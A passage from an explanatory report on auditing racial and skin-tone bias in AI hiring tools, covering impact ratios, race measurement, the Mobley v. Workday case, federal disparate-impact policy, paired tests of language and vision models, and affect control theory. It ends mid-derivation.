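This gap could arise because some applicants played on worse devices or had less practice with timed games. The groups may also have differed, on average, in a trait the games measure. That difference would belong to the rational component only if the trait matters for the job, and the researchers had no data to check that.

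Appearance could also have mattered earlier, when managers met and hired the current employees whom the employer later chose as examples of success. If those managers had avoided dark-skinned applicants for years, and the people they hired instead tended to play the games in a certain way, the model would score that style of play higher. Its scores could then reflect the managers' reaction to skin color without any visual input. All of these causes could produce the same impact ratio, so an auditor who has only the ratio can't tell which ones are responsible.

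Equal selection rates are no better as evidence that a reaction is absent. The sales manager's unease takes two points off every dark-skinned applicant's score. Suppose 50 of 100 light-skinned applicants have records worth at least 6, and 50 of 100 dark-skinned applicants have records worth at least 8. With a cutoff of 6, the manager selects 50 from each group. The impact ratio is 1.0, but any dark-skinned applicant with a record worth 6 or 7 has lost an interview because of the manager's unease.

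Detecting a reaction to race or appearance requires changing the applicant's appearance while keeping the record the same, as paired tests do. Selection rates are better for finding where a disparity exists, whatever its cause.

### Differences within a racial group

Averaging over a racial group hides differences in the same way as averaging over jobs. Suppose a tool makes these selections:

| Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
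|---|---|---|
| White | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| Black, lighter-skinned | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| Black, darker-skinned | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| All Black applicants | 40 of 100 | 40% |

The impact ratio by race is 40 / 45 = 0.89, which passes. The ratio of darker-skinned to lighter-skinned Black applicants is 20 / 60 = 0.33. Darker-skinned Black applicants are also selected less than half as often as white applicants, but the higher selection rate of lighter-skinned Black applicants hides this in the ratio by race.

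The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles the sentencing records that Blair, Judd and Chapleau studied, where Black and white inmates received similar sentences on average despite differences within each race. Title VII forbids discrimination by color as well as race, so a darker-skinned Black applicant can have a claim even if the employer hires many lighter-skinned Black applicants. Local Law 144 does not require a comparison by skin tone, and employers rarely have the data to make one.

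### Ways of measuring race and skin tone

The simplest method is to ask people how they identify, as employers normally do for legal purposes. But many people don't answer, as the pymetrics data show, and an interviewer reacts to how a candidate looks and may never see the form.

An observer's judgment of someone's race is closer to what the interviewer perceives. Observers usually agree with people who call themselves Black or white, but much less often with people in some other groups. Elizabeth Arias and colleagues at the National Center for Health Statistics compared the race on death certificates with what the same people had earlier told census interviewers. The records nearly always matched for Black and white people, but about 40% of those who had identified as American Indian or Alaska Native had a different race on the certificate. Funeral directors record the race, sometimes after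 asking the family and sometimes from the person's appearance, so the comparison is only a rough test of perception.

Observers also disagree about race. Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner studied a survey in which interviewers repeatedly recorded the race of the same Americans between 1979 and 1998. The recorded race of about 20% of them changed at least once. This variation is useful for studying reactions because it shows that different recruiters may see the same applicant as belonging to different groups.

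If an auditor has no self-reports and no pictures, a third method estimates race from names and addresses. Lenders and regulators often use a version called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which assumes that surname and neighborhood are independent within each race:

P(race given surname and neighborhood) ∝ P(race given surname) × P(neighborhood given race)

Americans named Williams, for example, are about equally likely to be Black or white. If a neighborhood's share of the country's Black population is three times its share of the white population, the odds that a Williams living there is Black rather than white are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

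Estimates like this can work fairly well for large groups but badly for individuals. In a 2014 study for a lenders' trade association, the consulting firm Charles River Associates tested the method on mortgage borrowers whose race was known. When the firm counted borrowers as African-American only if their estimated probability was at least 80%, it correctly identified fewer than a quarter of the African-American borrowers. The method will usually classify a Black applicant with a common surname in a mostly white suburb as white. It is also useless for studying reactions to appearance within a racial group, because siblings with the same surname and address get the same estimate even if one is much darker.

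Skin-tone scales measure one visible feature directly. A rater compares a person or a picture with the scale. A dermatologist developed the six-type Fitzpatrick scale to describe how skin responds to sunlight. The sociologist Ellis Monk's ten-shade scale covers darker skin in more detail.

Skin tone ratings depend partly on the rater. In 2002, Mark Hill found that white interviewers rated Black respondents as darker than Black interviewers did, and that Black interviewers rated white respondents as lighter than white interviewers did. Instruments avoid the rater's influence but can have other problems. In 2021, John Howard and colleagues compared several methods with readings from a device held against the skin. Fitzpatrick types predicted the readings poorly, and estimates from photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions varied widely for the same person.

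The best of these methods for studying visual reactions is to have several people rate the image that the evaluator or model received. They should rate skin tone separately from other features, such as hair and facial shape. The raters should resemble the evaluators whose reactions are in question, and the auditor should report how closely the raters agree with one another. Bad lighting matters less here than it would in measuring someone's true skin color, because if a dim webcam makes an applicant look darker, the recruiter or model responds to that darker image.

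The legal comparison between racial groups still requires self-reported race. An auditor who has both self-reports and ratings of appearance can look for a gap between races and then for differences within each race, as in the example above. But collecting these ratings would require an employer to store judgments about applicants' looks, which it has good reason to keep from recruiters.

### Mobley v. Workday

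A published ratio changes little unless someone can act on it. *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California, is the main US test of whether applicants can sue the vendor of hiring software. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled.

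Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the disparate-impact claims continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they had given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants could join.

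In June 2026, the court refused to dismiss claims against Workday under California law, holding that the company's headquarters in the state was a sufficient basis for them, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. More than 15,000 people have joined the collective action over age discrimination, and the plaintiffs now want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability.

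On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed those classes and moved to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings. Workday argues that it only supplies software and made none of the disputed hiring decisions. It says the plaintiffs are challenging three separate features: one compares résumés with job postings, another measures how well an application fits an opening, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them, with different training data, and each customer decides whether and how to use them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age collective.

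The dispute is partly about whether applicants' experiences can be pooled. The plaintiffs need to show that applicants to hundreds of employers faced something in common, and Workday replies that their experiences are too different. The pymetrics study lends some support to each side. Models from one vendor produced very different ratios at different positions, which is a reason to examine each job separately. But the same applicants also failed repeatedly across employers, so there is reason to examine the vendor as a whole too. Workday's tools work differently from the pymetrics games, though, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

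### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has largely stopped using disparate impact, the legal theory on which the four-fifths rule depends. The theory dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing test score for certain jobs. The Supreme Court held these requirements unlawful, whatever the company had intended, because they excluded more Black applicants and had no significant relation to job performance. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

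In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize enforcement of disparate-impact claims, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). That September, the EEOC moved to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch, set out the legal argument in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

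The office concluded that the EEOC's rules, including the Uniform Guidelines, are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of likely intent. In its view, employers who fear such liability will make decisions based on race to avoid it. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009.

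The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. An employer could defend a practice by showing that it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Tests would count as job-related unless a challenger showed otherwise. Challengers would also have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it.

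The worry about incentives has some force, because an employer judged by a ratio has a reason to improve it, and choosing people by race is the quickest way. But "convenient" is a very loose reading of "business necessity." Under that reading, Duke Power could probably have justified its diploma requirement, unless a court inferred intent to discriminate from the company's history of open segregation.

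The change would matter a great deal for reactions to appearance. A model that learns a penalty from interviewers' ratings has no intent, and its developer may not have intended the penalty either. Under the office's reading, an applicant could show a large disparity and still lose if the employer had a plausible reason for using the software. A score based on facial shape might still be open to legal challenge, because employers would find it hard to explain what facial shape has to do with most jobs.

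The office's reasoning could also threaten attempts to reduce disparities, because the office considers even race-neutral steps intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. A vendor that penalizes group differences when training its model, as HireVue does, might have to defend that choice. The opinion does not settle the matter, and the vendor could answer that its purpose is to remove errors from the ratings, not to balance the results.

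The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains. People can still bring private lawsuits and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). A footnote excludes age discrimination, so the opinion does not address the age claims against Workday. The opinion still accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination.

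The EEOC has continued to withdraw its older policies. It has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). In October 2026, it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

Another proposal would affect the data that audits rely on. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the race and sex of their workforce to the EEOC each year on a form called the EEO-1. In July 2026, the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement, according to Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*. The chair, Andrea Lucas, said the reports may encourage employers to discriminate. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against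 the proposal, said it would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers.

The reports cover employees, not applicants, so they can't show whether a tool rejects one group more often. But Local Law 144 relies on the federal reporting rule to define the groups that an auditor must compare. If the EEOC repeals that rule, New York may have to write its own list of racial categories, and it could then decide whether to add skin tone.

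## What paired tests show and miss

A *paired test* changes a signal of race, keeps the rest of the application the same and compares the decisions. If Emily and Lakisha send the same résumé and an employer calls only Emily, either the name or chance made the difference. Chance mostly evens out over thousands of pairs, so a consistent gap is probably due to the names.

Economists used paired tests on employers long before anyone used them on hiring software. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, a 2004 study of employers in Boston and Chicago, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran the much larger experiment that Bommasani and colleagues later compared with the pymetrics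 data. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent most jobs four pairs of applications. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Employers contacted about 25% of the white-named applicants and 23% of the Black-named ones. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for other characteristics.

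The researchers also drew each applicant's sex, age, school and work history at random, so the two applications in a pair differed in more than race. Because these differences favor neither race on average, they have little effect on the comparison across 83,000 applications, but a single pair cannot prove discrimination. An auditor can test software more strictly by submitting the same file twice and changing only the name.

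As with the pymetrics data, the average obscures wide variation. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The test also can't show whether discrimination comes from dislike or mistaken belief. Kline and colleagues found larger gaps in industries where jobs involve more social interaction, which could reflect managers' worry about prejudiced customers or their own unease.

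### Fourteen language models

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) was an early use of paired testing on language models. The researchers had several models assess applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district and found moderate race and gender disparities.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models on a much larger scale. They took 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs and made up four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in a pair differed only in name. The researchers told the model to act as a hiring manager, gave it the posting's company, job title, location and date, and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. The model judged each candidate separately.

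Only pairs with different decisions affect the racial gap:

gap = (pairs where only the white-named candidate got a yes − pairs where only the Black-named candidate did) / all pairs

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, this gives (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favor of white names. Of the thirteen newer models, none significantly favored white names and nine significantly favored Black names, although two of those nine results would not remain significant after a correction for testing fourteen models. The table shows eight of the fourteen models.

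| Model | Release | Share of candidates given a yes | Gap (points; positive favors white names) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 2.12 | 1.82 to 2.43 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −0.73 to 0.02 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
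| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | −0.48 to 0.21 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 |

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across model generations. The evidence for the newer models is good, but the evidence for 2023 comes from a single model. Another 2023 study, by Alex Tamkin and colleagues, had already found a language model that favored women and minorities, so models of that time did not all favor the same groups.

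Gao and colleagues also suggest that developers' training against bias first overcorrected and then became more neutral. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini fit that explanation. GLM-5.1 does not, because it is the newest model in the audit but has the second-largest gap in favor of Black names. The audit didn't compare training methods, so the explanation is a guess.

The gap for GPT-3.5-turbo almost exactly matches the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among employers. Gao and colleagues present the model's gap as larger than the human one because they compare it with a figure of 1.6 points. But the model accepted 91% of candidates, so a gap of this size means it rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than white-named ones. It also favored men by 1.9 points, while ten of the other twelve models tested favored women, by as much as 5.8 points for Claude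 3 Haiku.

Names can affect individual decisions even when the average gap between races is near zero. GPT-oss-120b favored Black names by only 0.16 points, but it gave the two candidates different answers in about 12% of pairs, favoring the white name in 1,382 and the Black name in 1,421. Some of these differences may be random variation in the model's output. In the rest, applicants won or lost a phone screen because of their name, but the effects nearly cancel out between the races.

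### When the test moves the result

Earlier audits of language models had reached contradictory results, sometimes for the same models. Martin Lukk's *FairFund-Bench* (2026) suggested that the form of the question might explain the contradictions. Models favored minority claimants when they rated appeals for charitable aid one at a time, but placed some minority claimants lower when they ranked several appeals side by side.

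Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same thing happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 applications in each field and put 40 names on every one, ten for each of four racial groups. Five current models then rated each application from 1 to 5, gave each a yes or no, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed. With follow-up tests, this took 40,726 requests.

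In some rankings, the purpose of the test was obvious because the four applications were identical except for names that each signaled a different race. The models ranked all four equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties are not evidence about how they treat race in particular. In other rankings, the researchers hid the purpose by mixing strong and weak applications. They rotated the names across these sets so that each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position.

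The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. Models rated Black-named job applicants 0.047 points higher than white-named ones on the five-point scale, about half the advantage in *FairFund-Bench*. The gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions was 0.2 percentage points and not significant. This is consistent with the larger audit by Gao and colleagues, in which nine of the thirteen newer models had gaps below one percentage point.

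Applications ranked higher when they were listed first, by an average of 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference is not significant, so position mattered about as much as race or gender, and perhaps more. Rewording the instructions or switching between ratings, decisions and rankings made no detectable difference. The paper's title therefore overstates its results, which support a narrower warning about the order of candidates. Because the demographic effects are so small, even a modest advantage for the first candidate could produce a false finding if one group's names tended to come first.

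Vohra and Ravikiran nearly produced such a finding. In a follow-up with reworded instructions, Black-named applicants at first seemed to score 0.32 standard deviations lower because the schedule had accidentally put Black names on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. They also asked the models what the disguised rankings were for. Given a list of options, the models chose "fairness test" 70% of the time, but they chose it 74% of the time for sets with no racial contrast. When the models answered in their own words, they named a fairness test for only 2% of the disguised rankings, so the list of options had prompted the earlier answers.

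Auditors also need to measure how much decisions vary when the input stays the same. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score the same 572 résumés seven times. On average, a run left out 30% of the résumés on GPT-6 Luna's usual top-five lists and 18% of those on GPT-6.1 Sol's. Adding a demographic label or a name removed 25% to 50% of top-five résumés for GPT-6 Luna and 4% to 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol, depending on the group. An auditor who ran each test once could easily mistake ordinary variation between runs for a reaction to race.

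The same study included JEV, a much more stable model that scores fixed answer options instead of writing text. Adding a white name to a résumé pushed 8.2% of top-five candidates off JEV's shortlist, while adding a Black name pushed off 3.6%. Without the white names for comparison, the 3.6% would have looked like a small penalty for being Black.

A model can also pass a paired test because it is bad at judging candidates. If it gives everyone a 7, it will score Emily and Lakisha the same. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience. An auditor can check for this by adding pairs that should get different scores, such as an experienced salesperson and an inexperienced one.

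### Why a name is a poor stand-in for a face

Names are easy to change, but they signal more than race. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found that people are less likely to perceive names such as Jalen and Nia as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. Highly educated Black mothers more often choose names like Jalen and Nia. An audit that uses names like DaShawn and Tanisha therefore signals race more clearly, but perhaps also signals poverty. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, warn that names may also signal income, education and citizenship, and recommend testing in advance how people perceive them.

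Class may not explain much of what employers did. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred class from names. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in how employers responded to individual first names of the same race and sex. But comparing those names with one another can't show whether employers associated all the Black names on the list with a poorer background.

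Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A familiar name may be a single token, while a rarer name may be split into several. According to *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026), 47.2% of white-associated names have their own token in at least one of the vocabularies studied, compared with 17.6% of Black-associated names. Part of a gap in a name audit could therefore come from how well a model has learned the name, regardless of the race it signals.

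The main limitation of tests that change only names is that they can't detect reactions to skin tone, hair or facial shape. In Polavieja's experiment, German and Dutch employers responded less often to applicants who looked Black, even when the names signaled the same ancestry. A name-only test would have missed this. It also can't distinguish a light-skinned applicant named Lakisha from a dark-skinned one. A vision-language model could therefore pass every name-based audit and still rate applicants with darker skin lower.

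### Changing a face in a picture

Testing for a reaction to a facial feature requires two pictures of the same person that differ only in that feature. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) developed a way to make such pairs with an image generator, which turns a long list of numbers into a realistic face. Small changes to the numbers produce small changes in the face.

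The researchers generated 5,000 random faces and paid people to rate each one for skin color, hair length, age, gender, facial hair, makeup and smiling. From these ratings, they worked out how to shift the numbers to make a face darker. The same shift might also lengthen the hair, if the two traits go together in the generator. To prevent this, they subtracted the part of the skin shift that overlaps with the hair shift. With only these two traits, the corrected shift is

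corrected skin shift = skin shift − (overlap × hair shift)

If each step toward darker skin also moves the face 0.3 steps toward longer hair, subtracting 0.3 steps of hair length keeps the hair the same. The researchers made 1,000 sets of eight faces this way, each covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. People then rated all 8,000 pictures, because the generator doesn't always produce the intended traits. The researchers dropped unrealistic and ambiguous faces and adjusted the results for any remaining differences in the measured traits.

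The researchers used the matched faces to test two programs that guess a person's gender. Such programs had made the most mistakes with dark-skinned women when tested on ordinary portraits of members of parliament. On the matched faces, hair length, age and facial hair affected the results, but skin color made almost no difference. The programs tended to misjudge women with short hair. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the portraits had short hair, which probably made this look like a problem with dark skin. The finding applies to two programs that the researchers trained themselves, and guessing gender is a different task from judging an applicant.

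The correction works only for traits that someone has measured. When the generator lengthened a man's hair, it often added a beard. When it made a dark-skinned face female, it tended to add earrings. Nobody had rated earrings, lighting or attractiveness. Lighting and attractiveness both matter in hiring, and dim light lowers the brightness of a face much as darker skin does. Suppose the darker versions also look two years older, and a hiring model subtracts 0.1 points for each year. The test would then show a 0.2-point penalty for dark skin, even if skin tone didn't affect the model's score. If the darker versions looked more attractive, the same kind of error could hide a real penalty.

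Newer tests edit real photographs. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations. They instructed an image editor to change only the face, and made ten versions of each photograph, showing a man and a woman from each of five racial groups. The versions share clothes, pose and background, unlike the pictures in FairLens, which show different people.

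The researchers then gave the pictures to five vision-language models released in 2024 and 2025. In one task, they showed a model two versions of a photograph and asked which person seemed likely to earn more. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices were very consistent. In 79% of the pairings between groups, it chose the same group more than nine times in ten. It often chose White men and usually passed over Black women. But the prompt asked the model to imitate how people in society might judge others, including by stereotype. A model that does this well can reproduce stereotypes, but it might not rely on them when it screens applicants.

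In another task, closer to hiring, each model received an occupation, a short biography and one version of a photograph, and recommended a salary. Changing only the face changed the recommended salary, but the size and direction of the effect depended on the model and the occupation. The racial gaps were largest for CEOs, with some models recommending much lower salaries for those who did not look white.

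Keeping the rest of the picture fixed changed the results considerably. When Gemini guessed salaries from ordinary photographs in an earlier benchmark, its answers for Black people departed from its overall pattern about five times as much as they did with the edited photographs. But for education, the departure was larger with the edited photographs, so an auditor can't assume that ordinary photographs always exaggerate a reaction to race.

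A separate model recognized the intended race and gender in 97.9% of the edited pictures it checked, but the person's expression had changed in 12.1%. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), which varied pose, lighting, expression and age separately in artificial faces, found that pose and expression affected face recognition programs more than age and lighting did. Chen and colleagues dropped the pictures with changed expressions from one of their tests and got much the same result. They acknowledge that the editor may have changed how old people looked, and they report no check of attractiveness. They also flipped the photographs left to right, a change that should be irrelevant to salary, and about 18% of the salary answers changed.

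Two additions would make such tests more convincing. People could rate every version for age, attractiveness, expression and lighting, as well as on a skin-tone scale. The auditor could also replace some white faces with other white faces to learn how much editing alone moves the score. Even then, a test that changes skin, facial shape and sometimes hair together can't show which change affected the score.

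### Is race something a test can change?

Better editing would not answer a deeper objection. The law professor Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that it is a mistake to think of discrimination as the effect of changing a person's race while everything else stays the same. In outline, the argument is:

1. A paired test measures the effect of race only if the two cases differ in race and nothing else.
2. So race must be a trait that can vary while everything else about a person stays fixed.
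3. But race is a social category, partly made up of things that a test would hold fixed, such as neighborhood, speech, dress and how other people treat someone.
4. If a test holds those things fixed, it leaves out part of what race is. If it changes them too, the two cases are no longer otherwise identical.
5. So no paired test measures the effect of race. Deciding whether someone discriminated also takes a view of what race means in that society and what fairness requires.

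A 1995 study of car dealers, which *Testing discrimination in practice* discusses at length, shows the difficulty. Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers to bargain at about 150 dealerships. The testers were of similar age and education, wore similar clothes and followed the same script. Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than their offers to white men. However, the testers kept their own accents, which might have caused part of the gap. One could call this a flaw, or argue that accent is part of how people understand race and that removing it would have removed some of the discrimination the study was meant to find. The data can't show which view is right.

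The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is convincing as a claim about people. But the conclusion applies only to tests presented as measuring race as a whole. In 2016, the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow described race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes skin color, names, dialect, neighborhood and social class. Researchers can't change all of these for a person, but they can often change one and measure the effect.

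This reply is especially strong for software. A hiring model scores a file, so an auditor doesn't have to imagine what the applicant's life would have been like as a member of another race. The auditor needs two files that differ in skin color and can then determine whether the model scores them differently. The result also matters legally for an employer, because a decision that depends on an applicant's perceived race is disparate treatment.

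The objection still limits what an auditor can conclude. A test might show that braided hair lowers a score, but it can't show whether this counts as racial discrimination. California settled that question by law in 2019, when it extended its ban on racial discrimination to hairstyles such as braids. A model that ignores skin tone may still react to dialect, so passing one test doesn't mean it would pass the others. An auditor also can't simply add up the effects of separate signals, because they may interact. In Polavieja's Spanish results, the effect of a brown-skinned appearance seemed to depend on the applicant's name.

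Another kind of test hides signals instead of changing them, so nobody has to say what a Black applicant would be like if she were white. An employer could score every real applicant twice, once from the video and transcript and once from the transcript alone. If the score gap between Black and white applicants is larger with the video, something in the video adds to it. But the video also contains clothing, lighting, manner and perhaps relevant evidence, so the test can't isolate the effect of the face.

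### Associations inside a model

Some researchers look for a reaction before any decision takes place. They borrow from psychology's Implicit Association Test, which measures how much faster people sort words and pictures when, for example, white faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces with unpleasant ones. A model has no comparable reaction time. It does represent each word or picture as a list of numbers, and a researcher can measure how similar two lists are. For each face, the researcher calculates

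s = average similarity to pleasant items − average similarity to unpleasant items

and then compares the two groups:

d = (average s for the first group − average s for the second group) / standard deviation of s across all the faces

If s averages 0.06 for white faces and 0.02 for Black faces, with a standard deviation of 0.05, then d is 0.8. This means the model places white faces closer to pleasant things fairly consistently, but d doesn't measure how many points a Black applicant would lose.

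In 2021, Ryan Steed and Aylin Caliskan applied this method to two image models trained on pictures without human labels. The models reproduced eight biases that psychologists had documented in people, from a harmless preference for flowers over insects to biases about race and gender.

Companies seldom give outsiders access to the numbers inside their language models, so Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues (2025) tested the models with prompts. They gave each model two names or group labels and a list of words, and told it to match each word with one of the two. Eight models that had seemed unbiased on standard tests produced widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The researchers also had the models choose between two people for different roles, and again found bias.

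A link between a group and "unpleasant" is at best a partial measure of the affective component. People who dislike a group tend to write about it in hostile terms, but a news report about racist violence also puts the group's name near unpleasant words, and its author may feel only sympathy. The model learns both patterns in the same way. Links to words such as "weapon" or "career" are closer to stereotypes than to feelings.

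The test also leaves out part of Hoey and Chan's affective component, which depends on the outcome as well as the person. Someone may feel warmly toward grandmothers and still find it jarring when a fire department hires one. An association between "grandmother" and "pleasant" would not predict that reaction.

The evidence that associations predict decisions is limited. Bai and colleagues found that their word-matching test predicted a model's choices between two people better than the older method based on similarity. But both tests force the model to choose one option, so a very slight preference can produce a nearly uniform result. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties and found no significant demographic differences, though they tested different models on different tasks.

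In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) measured associations and recruiting decisions in the same six small models. The models recommended women less strongly for jobs whose advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive," and the association tests showed large gender differences, with d between 1.01 and 1.45. The researchers treat the associations as support for the recruiting result. But finding both in the same models doesn't show that the associations lead to the recommendations, since a model can have information about gender without using it.

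A better study would measure associations in many hiring models and then run paired tests on all of them. If the models with the strongest associations also marked down dark-skinned faces the most, an association test could be a quick early warning. Until someone shows this for hiring, an auditor who finds a strong association still has to test the model's decisions.

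## Measuring the affective component and dividing it out

An employer who learns from a paired test that its scores change with an applicant's race still needs better scores. Hoey and Chan propose calculating them with a method called affective normalization. The method divides a biased estimate of how well someone will do by a separate measure of how people feel about giving that person the job. If people feel twice as comfortable hiring one kind of applicant as another, the method assumes that the same factor distorts their estimates of success, and it roughly doubles the estimate for the second kind of applicant.

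Division can undo a feeling that shrinks every estimate in the same proportion, but not one that subtracts a fixed amount. The sales manager's unease took 2 points off every dark-skinned applicant's score. An applicant whose record was worth 8 got a 6, and dividing by 0.75 recovers the 8. But an applicant whose record was worth 4 got a 2, and dividing that by 0.75 gives only 2.7.

### Affect control theory

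The measure of feeling comes from affect control theory, which the sociologist David Heise introduced in the late 1970s. In *Affect Control Theory*, Robinson, Smith-Lovin and Wisecup explain that every word for a person or an act has an emotional meaning as well as a dictionary one. "Winner" and "hero" have different definitions but feel much alike. According to the theory, people act to keep these emotional meanings steady.

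Researchers measure the emotional meaning of a word with three ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (powerful or weak) and activity (lively or quiet). The psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues found that these three dimensions captured people's reactions to a wide variety of concepts in many countries. Participants rate each word on scales from −4.3 to 4.3, and researchers average the answers. The table shows the ratings that Hoey and Chan use, which come from a survey of Indiana University undergraduates in 2002 and 2003.

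| Word | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Hire | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Fire from a job | −1.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Saleslady | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Student | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Delinquent | −1.8 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Criminal | −2.4 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The theory describes an event as an actor, a behavior and an object (the person acted on), as in "manager hires student." An event changes how people see everyone involved. A boss who browbeats an employee at an office party, for example, seems less good than bosses in general. Researchers have estimated equations that predict these changes from the original ratings. In one that Robinson and colleagues reproduce, how good the actor seems afterward depends about equally on how good the actor seemed before (a coefficient of 0.468) and how good the behavior is (0.425). The object's goodness has little direct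 effect (0.055), but another term multiplies it by the goodness of the behavior. A manager who does something kind for a person with a bad reputation therefore seems less good than one who does it for someone people like.

Deflection is the total change that an event causes:

deflection = sum of (usual rating − rating after the event)²

The sum covers nine ratings, three each for the actor, the behavior and the object. If an event lowers a manager's evaluation from 1.0 to 0.2, that change alone adds 0.64 to the sum. "Mother hugs child" has a low deflection, and "mother strikes child" has a much higher one. *Learning affective meanings that derives the social behavior* (2022) uses a slightly different definition, the unsquared distance.

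There is reasonable evidence that deflection predicts some kinds of behavior. *Affect Control Processes* (2013) cites many studies in which people were less likely to take actions with high deflection, including studies of how people talked when playing leaders in a simulated business and how members of small groups took turns in conversation. Choosing among job applicants is a different task, so these findings may not apply to it.

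Deflection also measures how jarring an event feels rather than how much people dislike the applicant. In the Indiana ratings, "manager fires student" has a higher deflection than "manager hires criminal," presumably because people think well of students.

### From a feeling to a corrected estimate

Hoey and Chan convert deflection into a tendency to make a decision about someone:

tendency ∝ e^(−a × deflection)

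The scale *a* sets how strongly feelings affect decisions. At *a* = 0, they have no effect. The corrected estimate is then

corrected estimate ∝ biased estimate / e^(−a × deflection)

This can give a number above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The method therefore corrects the estimates of success and failure separately and rescales them so that they add up to 1.

The justification starts from a basic rule of probability:

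P(hired and successful) = P(successful if hired) × P(hired)

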